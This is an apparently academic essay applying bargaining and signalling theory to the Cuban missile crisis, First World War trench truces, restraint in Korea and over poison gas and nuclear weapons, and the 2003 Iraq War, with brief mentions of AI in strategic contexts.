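B can also try to show its resolve through actions. Fearon argued that an action is informative only if its costs might deter a less resolved state from taking it. He listed five common methods: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and creating a political penalty for backing down. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997), he later distinguished signals that sink costs from signals that tie a leader's hands.

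Suppose B holds a territory that A might seize. B would have an even chance of winning it back in a war, and would suffer losses of 3 either way. If B values the territory at 10, a war is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to it, so it will fight. If B values the territory at only 2, a war is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so it will give the territory up. A will stay away only if it believes B would fight.

A sunk cost is one that B pays in advance and cannot recover, such as the expense of keeping troops nearby. If B values the territory at 2, it will not spend more than 2 to keep it. If B values it at 10, it would spend up to 8, since its alternative is a war worth 2. Any expense between 2 and 8 therefore shows that B is serious, even if the troops would make no difference to the fighting.

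A leader who ties his hands is punished only if he later backs down. The usual example is a public promise to fight, which creates audience costs, the political punishment that voters or allies would impose if he broke it. If those costs are 3, even a B that values the territory at 2 would rather fight than give way. The promise does B no harm if A stays away, but if A attacks anyway, B ends up in a war it did not want. A B that places a low value on the territory will therefore not make the promise if A is more than 50 percent likely to attack regardless.

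In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but the risk of war is greater. Fearon was puzzled that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to work in every real case. Costly signals can also show restraint, which matters for states racing to build advanced AI.

### Leaving something to chance

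Nuclear weapons made threats of war much harder to believe. If a war would destroy both countries, a leader who promises to start one over a small dispute is promising to destroy their own country. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on such commitments, Reiter (2025) describes the American fear that a president would back down rather than start such a war.

Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never choose nuclear war might still do something that made an accidental war more likely, such as moving its forces close to the enemy's. Using this risk to make an opponent back down is called brinkmanship.

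Suppose winning a dispute is worth 1 to a government, giving way is worth 0, and nuclear war is worth −20. The government would never start the war deliberately, but it would accept a risk of almost 5 percent if that would make the other side give way. If winning were worth only 0.5 to its opponent, the opponent would accept a risk of only about 2.4 percent, so it should back down first. Steps that each look acceptable can also add up to a much larger risk. If ten steps each carry a 1 percent chance of war, the total chance of war is almost 10 percent.

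Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, model the Cuban missile crisis as a game of Chicken played over time, in which both sides can practise brinkmanship. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, point out a tension in the theory behind such models. Its strategists thought governments could exploit the risk of nuclear war, but they also argued that nuclear war was too absurd for anyone to want and that fear of it kept both superpowers cautious. If both were that cautious, it is hard to see why either would deliberately raise the risk.

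### The deployment and the blockade

Soviet leaders gave final approval to the Cuban operation on 10 June 1962. According to an insider's account published by the Arms Control Association, Soviet officials including the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Americans through the summer and early autumn that there were no nuclear missiles in Cuba and would be none. On 4 September President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviets against putting offensive missiles there. The warning came too late to affect their original decision, and three days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added more nuclear weapons to the shipment. But the warning probably made it harder for Kennedy to tolerate the missiles once he knew about them.

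The secret deployment fits the risk-reward trade-off well. Khrushchev seems to have hoped to present Kennedy with finished missiles that only force could remove, and he could not be sure how Kennedy would respond. Chance affected when Kennedy found out. He learned of the missile sites from aerial photographs on 16 October, and by 27 October the Soviet missile division could fire from all 24 of its launchers. If the photographs had come two weeks later, he would have had to respond to working missiles.

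On 22 October Kennedy revealed the missiles in a televised speech and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. The speech tied his hands by staking his reputation on getting the missiles out. The blockade was a sunk cost because it took money to mount, and it created some risk of an accidental clash by bringing American warships close to Soviet ones. It also let Khrushchev decide whether to use force at sea. By 25 October ships carrying parts of the missile division had turned back. Costly signals explain this better than luck does, since both governments kept control of their ships. But the blockade could not remove the missiles already in Cuba.

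### Weapons that Washington did not know about

American planners also had to consider an invasion. The Pentagon estimated that it would cause 18,500 American casualties, but did not know what weapons the Soviet troops in Cuba had. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute, counts 98 short-range nuclear warheads on the island: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. American intelligence detected none of them. Analysts saw Luna launchers in photographs but discounted the possibility that the rockets had nuclear warheads, and they mistook the cruise missiles for conventional coastal defences. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), the former defence secretary Robert McNamara and other American veterans of the crisis said they learned of these weapons only when a Soviet general disclosed them that year.

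This supports Fearon's claim that hidden military strength can make a rival underestimate how destructive a war would be. It is less clear why the Soviets hid these warheads. Before Kennedy's speech on 22 October, revealing them would have exposed the whole operation. After the speech, that reason was much weaker, and a public warning might have deterred an invasion. The Soviets still did not disclose them, so the warheads cannot be what stopped Kennedy from invading.

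Historians disagree about whether Soviet commanders in Cuba had permission to use the weapons if the Americans landed. The general who disclosed the weapons said the defence minister had authorised their use orally, but the minister never signed the written order. On 27 October Moscow banned any use without its approval. The National Security Archive thinks the troops would almost certainly have fired the weapons at an invading force anyway. Its evidence is mainly what veterans said decades later and inferences from the ban, and troops who obeyed the ban would have waited for Moscow's approval. But the troops were physically able to fire without approval, so Moscow had to rely on their obedience.

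### The submarine B-59

The Soviets had also sent four submarines towards Cuba, each carrying a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. On 27 October American ships tracking one of them, B-59, dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface, not knowing about the nuclear torpedo. B-59 surfaced that night because its batteries were exhausted. Aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their guns nearby.

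Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, described what happened on B-59 in an interview with the National Security Archive (2022). He said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought the war had started, ordered an urgent dive and told his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He calmed the captain, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

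Ketov was not on board, and it is uncertain how close Savitsky came to firing. Arkhipov was on the conning tower, but in his only known public account, in 1997, he did not mention his own role. He described the use of weapons only as something that could have happened.

The incident was a loss of control rather than successful brinkmanship, and it ended safely partly by luck. A risk can put pressure on leaders only if they know about it, but Washington was unaware of the torpedo, and the submarine commanders hid the incident from their own superiors. The Americans meant the depth charges as a harmless signal, so the case also shows that a signal can fail because the other side misreads it, even when nobody is bluffing.

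### The secret trade

On the same day a Soviet officer in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without orders from Moscow. That evening Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's report, *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962), Kennedy warned him of a chain reaction if American planes began to return fire. Kennedy also said that some American generals were "itching for a fight" and that the situation might get out of control.

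This is close to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, since Kennedy was describing a war that neither government would choose. He had a reason to exaggerate the pressure from the generals, but Khrushchev knew that the plane really had been shot down and that he had not ordered it. The part of the warning that Khrushchev could confirm was therefore an accident that Washington had not arranged. Kennedy also told Dobrynin that his wish for an answer the next day was "a request, and not an ultimatum", and he offered a concession.

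Khrushchev had sent two letters. The first, on 26 October, privately offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The second was public and also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The annotated *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* begin with Kennedy's advisers unsure which offer was real. The president publicly accepted the terms of the first letter, while his brother told Dobrynin that the missiles in Turkey could go within four to five months if the Soviets kept the agreement secret. Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw his missiles.

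The trade supports Fearon's argument that governments can divide an apparently indivisible stake by adding other concessions. The missiles would either stay in Cuba or leave, but the Americans could also offer to remove the Jupiters. The secrecy also shows that audience costs mattered to Kennedy, because he feared a public trade would damage NATO. He told former president Eisenhower that "we couldn't get into that deal", as the History News Network recounts. According to the National Security Archive, surviving officials did not fully acknowledge the agreement until 1989. But if a leader can hide a concession, a public promise to stand firm constrains him less than it appears to.

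The settlement also left a commitment problem. The United States had made only a spoken promise to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), the ambassador reported that Robert Kennedy had returned a letter in which Khrushchev referred to it. The United States still removed the missiles in April 1963, perhaps partly because Khrushchev could have embarrassed Kennedy by revealing a broken promise. The promise not to invade Cuba was weaker. Castro refused to admit United Nations inspectors, and the chronology in Slantchev (2019) dates the American withdrawal of the promise to 14 December, though no invasion followed.

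The bargain did not cover the short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviets at first planned to leave them in Cuba. Khrushchev's envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, changed his mind after Castro ordered Cuban gunners to fire at low-flying American aircraft and seemed impossible to control. To justify removing the weapons, Mikoyan told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law prohibited their transfer. The National Security Archive thinks he probably invented the law, which would mean he was only pretending to have no choice. The last warheads left on 1 December.

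### Did signals or the balance of forces decide the outcome?

Early accounts by Kennedy's associates praised his skilful handling of the crisis. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) describes how historians have moved towards seeing the crisis as a dangerous draw that involved miscalculation, late compromise and luck.

Others think that American military strength made the result likely from the start. According to the History News Network, Theodore Voorhees argues that both leaders knew the United States held "all the cards", with twenty times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. He thinks both were anxious to settle and competed to make an acceptable offer. The Americans also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, which helps explain why the Soviets did not challenge the blockade.

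But the Soviets were already far behind in warheads when they approved the deployment in June, so the gap can't explain why they took the risk and then abandoned the deployment in October. The obvious change is that Khrushchev now knew Kennedy would act. Even a country with more warheads would suffer badly in a nuclear war. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that millions of Americans would die in one, and President Kennedy gave up the Jupiter missiles to avoid it. According to research cited in Kim and Martín's *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021), nuclear retaliation is usually infeasible, partly because the opponent can strike back.

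Reiter accepts that threats can matter but denies that Kennedy or Khrushchev practised brinkmanship. In *Untied Hands*, he argues that governments want to remain free to stay out of a war, so they avoid creating real risks of an accidental one. He also finds no state that has given computers the power to start a war, although an automatic response would make a threat more believable. Much of what the leaders did in October 1962 fits his argument. Kennedy chose a blockade over an air strike, Khrushchev turned his ships around, and Moscow prohibited its troops from using nuclear weapons without permission.

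Reiter goes further and argues that the crisis was much less dangerous than most people believe, because accidental escalation to war has almost never happened since 1945. That record is weaker evidence than it looks. If ten crises each carried a 5 percent risk of nuclear war, there would be about a 60 percent chance of avoiding it in all ten. Researchers can't rerun 1962 to measure the risk, but they now simulate nuclear crises in which language models lead imaginary countries.

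Leaders who want to avoid a war also depend on people they do not directly control. Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, treats failures within the two countries' armed forces as a possible cause of accidental nuclear war, and the U-2 and B-59 incidents both support this view. Sherwin (2020), in *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, gives some of the credit for peace to Castro, who made Khrushchev fear that the Americans were about to attack. Because Khrushchev feared a deliberate war rather than an accidental one, this account supports ordinary deterrence more than brinkmanship. Sherwin also emphasises luck, as did the former secretary of state Dean Acheson.

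American strength probably explains why Khrushchev made the larger public concession, but not why both sides hurried to settle on 27 and 28 October. The fear that Robert Kennedy expressed to Dobrynin, that their own forces might start a war before the two sides could agree, explains the hurry better.

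## Trench truces, poison gas and Korea: limits that enemies kept

Enemies at war sometimes keep limits that either side could break at any time, even though they often cannot negotiate, as the American and Soviet governments were able to do in October 1962, and no court would enforce an agreement if they made one. In the First World War, some soldiers on both sides deliberately shot to miss. Britain and Germany prepared for gas warfare in the Second World War but did not use gas against each other. In Korea, American and Chinese troops fought for more than two years without either country attacking the other's home territory.

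### Quiet sectors on the Western Front

By the end of 1914 the armies in France and Belgium had dug in along a front of about five hundred miles. In many places the infantry on both sides stopped trying to kill each other, a practice that historians call "live and let live". The sociologist Tony Ashworth documented this using the diaries, letters and memories of men from nearly all of the 57 British divisions, and some French and German sources. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) used Ashworth's evidence to test a theory of how cooperation can arise between opponents.

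Some of the earliest truces began at mealtimes, because both sides had to fetch their rations after dark. In the summer of 1915 one soldier noted that it would be easy to shell the crowded supply road behind the enemy's trenches. Nobody did, because the enemy would have retaliated by shelling the road that brought up the soldier's own food. Bad weather also started truces, which sometimes continued after the weather improved.

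Commanders easily suppressed open agreements, such as the fraternising at Christmas 1914. They court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions. Silent understandings were harder to detect. In one sector the British fired a gun at seven every evening, which satisfied headquarters but hurt no one because they always aimed at the same spot. Some Germans crept out beforehand to watch the shell burst.

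The soldiers also made sure the enemy did not mistake their restraint for weakness. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. A British officer wrote that his men seldom used rifle grenades because the Germans fired back three for every one.

### When repetition makes restraint pay

Axelrod treated each quiet sector as a Prisoner's Dilemma that two small units played again and again. Suppose each unit gets 3 points in a round if both hold their fire and 1 if both shoot to kill. If only one shoots, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Shooting scores higher in the short run whatever the enemy does, so both units would shoot if they met only once. It scores higher because a unit that weakens the enemy now is more likely to survive any major battle its commanders order later.

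Now suppose they expect to meet again, and each counts the next round as worth a fraction w of the present one. Each holds its fire until the other attacks, and after that shoots in every round. The two choices are then worth:

- Keeping the truce: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)
- Breaking it: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)

Keeping the truce is at least as good as attacking when 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which simplifies to w ≥ 1/2, so the next round must count at least half as much as the present one. If w is 0.8, the truce is worth 15 and an attack is worth 9. If w is 0.25, the truce is worth 4 and an attack about 5.3.

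The fraction w depends on how much the soldiers care about the future and on how likely they are to face the same enemy again. If the chance of another round is 30 percent, w is at most 0.3, however patient they are.

The threshold also depends on how the victim responds. If the victim retaliates only once and the attacker doesn't shoot back, the attacker gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round. The truce then holds only if w is at least 2/3. Heavier retaliation can lower the threshold, which may be why soldiers answered one grenade with three. The threshold cannot go below 1/2, because an attacker who keeps shooting always gets at least 1 per round.

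A known end date would undermine the truce. Both units would shoot in the last round, when they no longer feared retaliation. They would then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. Battalions in the trenches changed places with their reserves about every eight days, which might have ended truces in this way. But the men leaving explained the local understandings to their replacements, so the truce could outlast any one battalion's stay.

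Repetition makes a truce possible but not certain. Constant shooting is also an equilibrium, because a unit that expects the other to shoot in every round does best by shooting too.

Axelrod had also studied the game by inviting people to submit computer programs that would play it repeatedly against each other. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport won with Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other program's previous move. Tit for Tat won a second tournament too, although some entrants had tried to improve on it, according to extracts from Axelrod's preface on the website Book Excerptise. It can never outscore the program it is playing, because it never defects first, but cooperating with many different programs gave it the highest total score. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never started a conflict, retaliated when attacked, forgave afterwards and was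 easy to understand. Researchers have since had language models play the same game.

If two players both use Tit for Tat and one defects by mistake, they take turns retaliating indefinitely. In the trenches, many shots missed, so retaliation tended to do less harm than the soldiers intended. Soldiers could also apologise. After a salvo landed near British and German troops who were standing in the open, a Saxon soldier climbed up and shouted, "We are very sorry about that; we hope no one was hurt," and blamed the Prussian artillery.

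### How commanders ended the truces

Allied generals, unlike the men in the trenches, wanted to keep fighting even when losses were equal, because they expected Germany to run out of soldiers first. But headquarters could not tell whether soldiers were really trying to hit the enemy. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever headquarters asked for proof that the unit had patrolled no-man's-land.

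Raids solved this problem for the generals. They ordered parties of between ten and two hundred men to kill or capture soldiers in the enemy's trenches. A successful raid brought back prisoners and a failed one left casualties, so a unit could not fake a raid. The British command had introduced raiding partly to show the French that it was doing its share, and did not foresee its effect on the truces. After a raid, neither side knew when or where the next attack would come. Headquarters also decided the size of the response, so soldiers could no longer let a quarrel die down.

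The same units still faced each other across the same ground, so repetition alone had not sustained the truces. Soldiers also had to be able to decide for themselves whether to shoot, and each side had to be able to see what the other had chosen.

Good Authority, a website about politics, argues that Axelrod was wrong to treat the trenches as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and credits the political scientist Joanne Gowa with making the same objection in 1986. A soldier who fired might give away his position, and killing one enemy did little to make him safer. If so, he might have preferred not to shoot even if nobody would retaliate, and he was not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A reader commenting on the blog post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years* (2010) replies that the soldiers played the game many times. Repeated play explains how they could escape a dilemma, but it doesn't show that they were in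 one. Axelrod's payoffs are therefore uncertain, and they probably differed between a rifleman and a gunner several miles back. The soldiers' letters still show that fear of retaliation mattered, most clearly for the ration wagons.

### Focal points

Enemies who face each other repeatedly have a reason to keep a limit, but they must still settle on the same one. Schelling argued that when they cannot talk, they do this by looking for a focal point, an outcome that stands out to all of them and that each therefore expects the others to choose.

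He tested the idea informally with puzzles in which people won a prize only if their answers matched. Asked to name heads or tails, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails. When he asked where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if they hadn't arranged a place or time, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling noted that many of them lived in New Haven, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central.

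People also found focal points when their interests differed. In one puzzle, if both players chose heads, the first won $3 and the second won $2. If both chose tails, the amounts were reversed, and if their choices differed, they got nothing. Of the 22 people who would have gained more from tails, 15 chose heads because they expected the other player to choose it.

In another puzzle, each player commanded an army and had to draw on a map the line it would occupy. Lines that overlapped or left a gap meant a battle. Most players drew their line along the river. The other 15 drew 14 different lines.

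Schelling concluded that limits in war must differ in kind from the alternatives, not just in degree. An army that retreats to a river can expect the enemy to believe it will stop there. If it stops in an open field, the enemy has no reason to think it won't retreat further. The best-known limit may favour one side, but the other side may still accept it because no other limit is equally obvious.

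### Korea

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force to defend it. When that force pushed north towards the Chinese border that autumn, China entered the war. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces Schelling's later list of the limits each side kept. The Americans did not bomb China or use nuclear weapons. Their enemies did not bomb South Korea, even the vital port area of Pusan, or attack American bases in Japan. They also did not attack American ships at sea, except by firing from the shore.

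Schelling thought geography made these limits easier to find. Water surrounded most of the battlefield, and the Yalu River marked much of the border with China. The 38th parallel had divided North from South before the war, and the peninsula's narrow "waist" was another obvious place to stop.

The 38th parallel was a weaker limit than the Chinese border. The North Koreans crossed it in June 1950, and the United Nations force crossed it in October. The 1953 armistice line runs near the parallel but mostly follows the positions the armies held at the time. A focal point may help exhausted enemies agree on where to stop, but the parallel did not stop either side when that side thought it could win. The restraint over China and Japan lasted throughout the war, probably because both governments feared a much larger war.

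### Limited war as a Stag Hunt

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a Stag Hunt. If both sides hold back, each gets 0.4. If both wage total war, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3.

Let q be the chance that the enemy will hold back. Restraint is then worth 0.4q, and total war is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.2q. Restraint is worth more only if 0.4q > 0.1 + 0.2q, or q > 0.5. At q = 0.6, restraint is worth 0.24 and total war 0.22. At q = 0.4, restraint is worth 0.16 and total war 0.18.

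A focal point can keep a war limited by making each side more than 50 percent sure that the other will show restraint (q > 0.5). The required confidence rises with the temptation to escalate. If waging total war on a restrained enemy were worth 0.38, a side would need to be more than 83 percent sure of the other's restraint. If it were worth more than 0.4, the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma, and even a side certain of the other's restraint would hold back only if it feared what the other would do in later rounds.

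### Why Britain and Germany did not use gas

Both sides used poison gas in the First World War, and governments around the world soon condemned it (Mattox, 2020). In the Second World War, Japan used gas in China, and Germany murdered Jews and other prisoners with it in death camps. But the European powers did not use gas against each other's armies or cities.

Schelling called this a largely tacit agreement and thought that its simplicity helped, because "no gas" was the one rule that both sides could identify without discussing it. A rule that allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning would have raised questions about what counted as a breach.

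Fear of retaliation is the most familiar explanation. Each side warned the other that it would respond in kind. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, agrees that this fear influenced the German armed forces but gives other reasons too. When the war began, Germany could not yet deliver many of its newest chemical agents. It was winning without them, and later it ran short of raw materials.

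*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) compared gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of non-military targets, which governments had also condemned between the wars. At the start of the war, Britain and Germany wanted to limit all three. The limits on submarines soon collapsed and those on bombing somewhat later, while the ban on gas survived. Accidents occurred in all three cases, so Legro asked why only some of them led to escalation.

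Legro argues that each military service had its own beliefs about how to fight. If a form of warfare suited those beliefs, officers blamed the enemy for any incident and pointed out the advantages of escalating. If it did not, they accepted accidents as accidents and kept quiet about evidence that might have led to reprisals. He argues that this explains the pattern better than the confusion of battle, the fear of being attacked first, or a tendency for armed forces to escalate in general.

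The comparison is useful because the enemies and the war are the same in all three cases. Public disapproval cannot fully explain the restraint over gas, because the public disapproved of all three practices. But the practices also differed in ways unrelated to military beliefs. Bombs aimed at a factory often hit houses, so a limit on bombing was easy to break by mistake and hard to interpret. Britain depended more on merchant shipping than Germany did, so it could not threaten equal retaliation for submarine attacks. Similarly, the artillery in the First World War had less reason than the infantry to keep the truces, because the enemy could not easily hit it back.

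Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, finds a similar pattern across the twentieth century. States mostly obeyed the treaties on chemical weapons, but limits on attacking civilians mostly failed. Rules on treating prisoners worked in some wars and not in others.

### Nuclear weapons and the moral explanation

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, because the United States held back even when it had little to fear. It had a near-monopoly on nuclear weapons for about the first ten years but did not use them in Korea or in the crises over Berlin and Taiwan's offshore islands, and it did not use them against Iraq in 1991. They make the same argument about gas. The United States did not use it against Japanese soldiers in the caves and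 tunnels of the Pacific islands, although it would have been very effective there and, in their judgement, Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind.

Price and Tannenwald conclude that people came to see both chemical and nuclear weapons as morally unacceptable, and that this changed what governments thought was in their interest. The moral objection did not follow automatically from how much damage the weapons did. Most Americans supported the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and incendiary raids on Tokyo had been more destructive. The stigma developed later, after the invention of the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and eventually covered small nuclear weapons too. They accept that chance, a shortage of bombs and doubts about the weapons' military value also played a part.

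Schelling's explanation relied less on morality. He thought nuclear weapons were different mainly because everyone expected governments to treat them as different. Nuclear weapons come in so many sizes that no limit on size or target would stand out, so the only obvious limit is not to use them at all. He warned that the first use might destroy this expectation permanently. A government that wants the expectation to protect it in later conflicts might therefore hold back even against an enemy without nuclear weapons.

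His explanation can account for many of the cases that Price and Tannenwald cite. It works less well for the late 1940s, when there was hardly any tradition to protect. Gas had a longer history, and using it against Japan could have led Germany to use it in Europe. But the Americans still did not use gas against Japan after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Moral objections may have mattered then, but so may a lack of preparation.

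### Which explanations depend on shared culture

Fear of retaliation depends least on culture. It can restrain any two parties that can harm each other, can tell when the other has attacked and expect to meet again. Axelrod stressed that the soldiers did not need to be friends. But they could guess what their enemies wanted because both sides had to eat, sleep and keep dry.

Focal points depend on what people notice and expect others to notice. Some may need little shared background, since anyone with a map can see that it shows only one river. Others, such as Grand Central Station, need a great deal. Goldstein doubts that humans and AI systems would share enough focal points to limit a war.

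In Legro's explanation, the beliefs belong to particular armed forces, whose members had to learn them and pass them on. Britain and Germany did not need to share them. Moral prohibition depends most on culture, because a government that withholds a weapon without fearing retaliation must care about what the weapon does or what others think of it.

The soldiers' feelings affected how the truces worked. Axelrod thought that months of restraint made some of them care about the men opposite, as the Saxon's apology suggests, while the raids made them want revenge. In his model, a truce can last without either feeling, but an apology can stop an accidental shot from starting a round of retaliation.

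## The Iraq War of 2003: how much the theory explains

On 20 March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. The American government claimed that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, was developing weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical and biological). The invaders found no such weapons and no consistent programme to make them. The war is a hard test for the bargaining model because it looks like a simple mistake. It is also unusually well documented, because American investigators could question Iraqi officials afterwards.

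Iraq had accepted a ban on these weapons in the ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War. United Nations inspectors left the country in 1998, and Saddam did not let them back until late 2002, when the United States was already threatening to invade. The inspectors found no stockpiles of banned weapons but could not show that none existed.

In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake (2010) assessed how well the bargaining model explains the war. The war was expensive and deadly enough to leave room for a deal. In *Commitment Problems*, a set of class slides on Lake's article, Wüest (2016) puts the American cost at more than $3 trillion and Iraqi deaths at between 100,000 and 600,000. The alternatives to war included continued inspections and sanctions, or exile for Saddam, perhaps with a large payment.

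### A promise that nobody could check

In the bargaining account, the United States and Iraq were disputing who would dominate the Gulf. A nuclear-armed Iraq would have been safe from invasion and could have reopened any deal it had made while weak. The United States therefore had the same reason to fight early as Germany did in 1914, when Russia was openly rearming. But Iraq's rearmament was only suspected, and Iraq could choose whether to rearm.

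Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue in *What Caused the Iraq War?* that this choice changes the theory. If the United States could have seen every attempt to build a nuclear weapon, it could have threatened to invade as soon as one began. Iraq would have had no reason to start, and there would have been no war, however much a weapon would have shifted the balance of power. War becomes possible only if the stronger side might miss an attempt and the weaker side might hope to build a weapon undetected. For weapons programmes, then, a commitment problem causes war only when combined with an information problem.

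A simplified example shows how doubt can lead to war. Suppose a preventive war would do the United States 1 unit of harm, while an Iraqi nuclear weapon would do it 5. If the United States can't tell whether Iraq is building a weapon, and war is the only sure way to stop it, war looks worthwhile once the chance that Iraq is building one exceeds 1/5, or 20 percent. If the feared harm rises to 20 units, any chance above 5 percent is enough. But a government that attacks whenever the chance is 6 percent will, on average, attack a country that isn't building a weapon 94 times out of 100.

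Debs and Monteiro think the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 lowered the threshold in this way. The attacks made American leaders more afraid of what Iraq might do with a nuclear weapon, such as pass it to terrorists, and less confident that their intelligence agencies would warn them. The same reasoning explains why the United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear programme. North Korea could have done enormous damage with conventional weapons. If the United States would lose 10 from a war and only 5 from a North Korean bomb, war is not worthwhile even when the programme is certain.

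This account assumes that fear of Iraqi weapons was the real motive. Butt (2019) objects that we know only that the weapons were the main public argument for war. Washington Monthly raises a related difficulty. Debs and Monteiro oppose bombing Iran's nuclear sites because it would cost too much. Yet the United States planned from the outset to occupy Iraq and make it a democracy, which was far more expensive than a strike like Israel's on an Iraqi reactor in 1981. One possible answer is that bombing would have left Saddam free to try again, while a new government might not have wanted to. That would explain why the United States wanted to remove him, but not why it expected the occupation to be easy.

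### Why Saddam did not prove that he had disarmed

In December 2002 Iraq told the United Nations that it had no banned weapons. A government hiding them would have said the same, so the statement was weak evidence. Saddam could have made it more believable by cooperating fully and early with the inspectors, but he had spent years obstructing them.

Lake argues that if Saddam had convinced the Americans that he had disarmed, he would also have shown Iran, Israel and his opponents at home that he was weak. Suppose that proof of disarmament would have added 10 percentage points to the chance that Iran or a revolt would bring him down. Ambiguity would then have been safer as long as it added less than 10 points to the chance of an American invasion. Such a small increase is plausible for the late 1990s, but much less so for early 2003, when American troops were gathering in Kuwait.

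The standard model has only two parties, so it leaves this problem out. Debs and Monteiro reply that Saddam had been addressing several audiences for more than a decade, so this cannot explain why the war came in 2003. They are right about the timing, but their own theory depends on American uncertainty, and Saddam's fear of his other enemies helps explain why that uncertainty lasted.

### What the two governments failed to see

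Lake's larger objection is to how both governments used the information they had. In Fearon's account, a state misjudges its rival because the rival hides something. Saddam underestimated American resolve, but the Americans were not hiding it. He expected Russia or France to prevent an invasion, and thought casualties would turn the American public against one if it came. According to Wüest's summary, bad news seldom reached him. Debs and Monteiro call his strategy risky but not irrational. The strategy became harder to defend as the invasion approached without Russia or France stopping it.

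Lake argues that nearly everyone in the American administration was convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons. If so, the theory cannot explain the American decision by uncertainty, because officials were confident in a false belief. Debs and Monteiro disagree. They argue that American officials were unsure whether Iraq had a weapons programme and feared that they would discover it too late.

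The response to the inspections can help us judge between these views. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Iraq has a weapons programme, and that each round of inspections would miss an existing programme 60 percent of the time. After one round that finds nothing, its estimate should fall to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or about 38 percent. If the rounds are independent, the estimate should fall below 20 percent after three such rounds and below 5 percent after six. A government with the lower threshold therefore has reason to inspect for longer, but enough rounds that find nothing should still give it reason to change its mind.

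If the government believes that Iraq can hide anything, it learns nothing from the inspections, and its estimate that Iraq has weapons stays at 50 percent. It can't reasonably become more confident that the weapons exist, because inspectors are at least as likely to find nothing when there are no weapons as when there are some. The National Interest's *Understanding Saddam* describes this error, in which a lack of evidence came to count as proof that Iraqi deception was working. Debs and Monteiro can explain why the Americans demanded a very high standard of proof, but not why anyone would treat the failure to find weapons as evidence that they existed.

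The Bush administration also badly misjudged what would happen after it won. Wüest lists four beliefs behind its expectation of a cheap victory:

- Iraqis would welcome the Americans as liberators.
- Oil revenue would pay for reconstruction.
- Religious and ethnic groups were unlikely to fight each other.
- The Iraqi army and police would survive and keep order.

Lake concludes that bargaining theory should include the cost of governing a defeated country, because an attacker who ignores it will overestimate the value of winning. He also wants a new theory of war that accounts for the ways people distort or overlook information.

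Debs and Monteiro accept that these errors happened but deny that the war depended on them. They point out that support for the war extended well beyond the administration, and that scholars still disagree about whether Al Gore would have invaded if he had won in 2000. But wide support does not show that the reasoning was sound, because many people may have relied on the same faulty estimates. If the administration had expected the war to cost $3 trillion, preventive war would have looked much less attractive in Debs and Monteiro's own model.

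Fey and Ramsay show that overconfidence on both sides can fail to explain a war between fully rational governments. They consider wars that happen only if both sides prefer fighting to a settlement. If each side sees that the other is also willing to fight, it should conclude that the other has good reasons for confidence and lower its own estimate of its chances. Fey and Ramsay find no equilibrium in which such governments fight because both are optimistic. The result does not settle the Iraqi case, because the United States could start the war without Saddam's agreement. But a historian who blames mutual overconfidence for a war may no longer be using the strict rational model.

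### Leaders who escape the costs

Lake suspected the administration may have deliberately avoided a realistic estimate of the war's cost, because the public would have been less willing to support an expensive war. Avoiding the estimate would have been a poor way to decide what was good for the country, but it could have served leaders who wanted the war. Fearon left such leaders out of his model, although he thought such mechanisms were "very important empirically".

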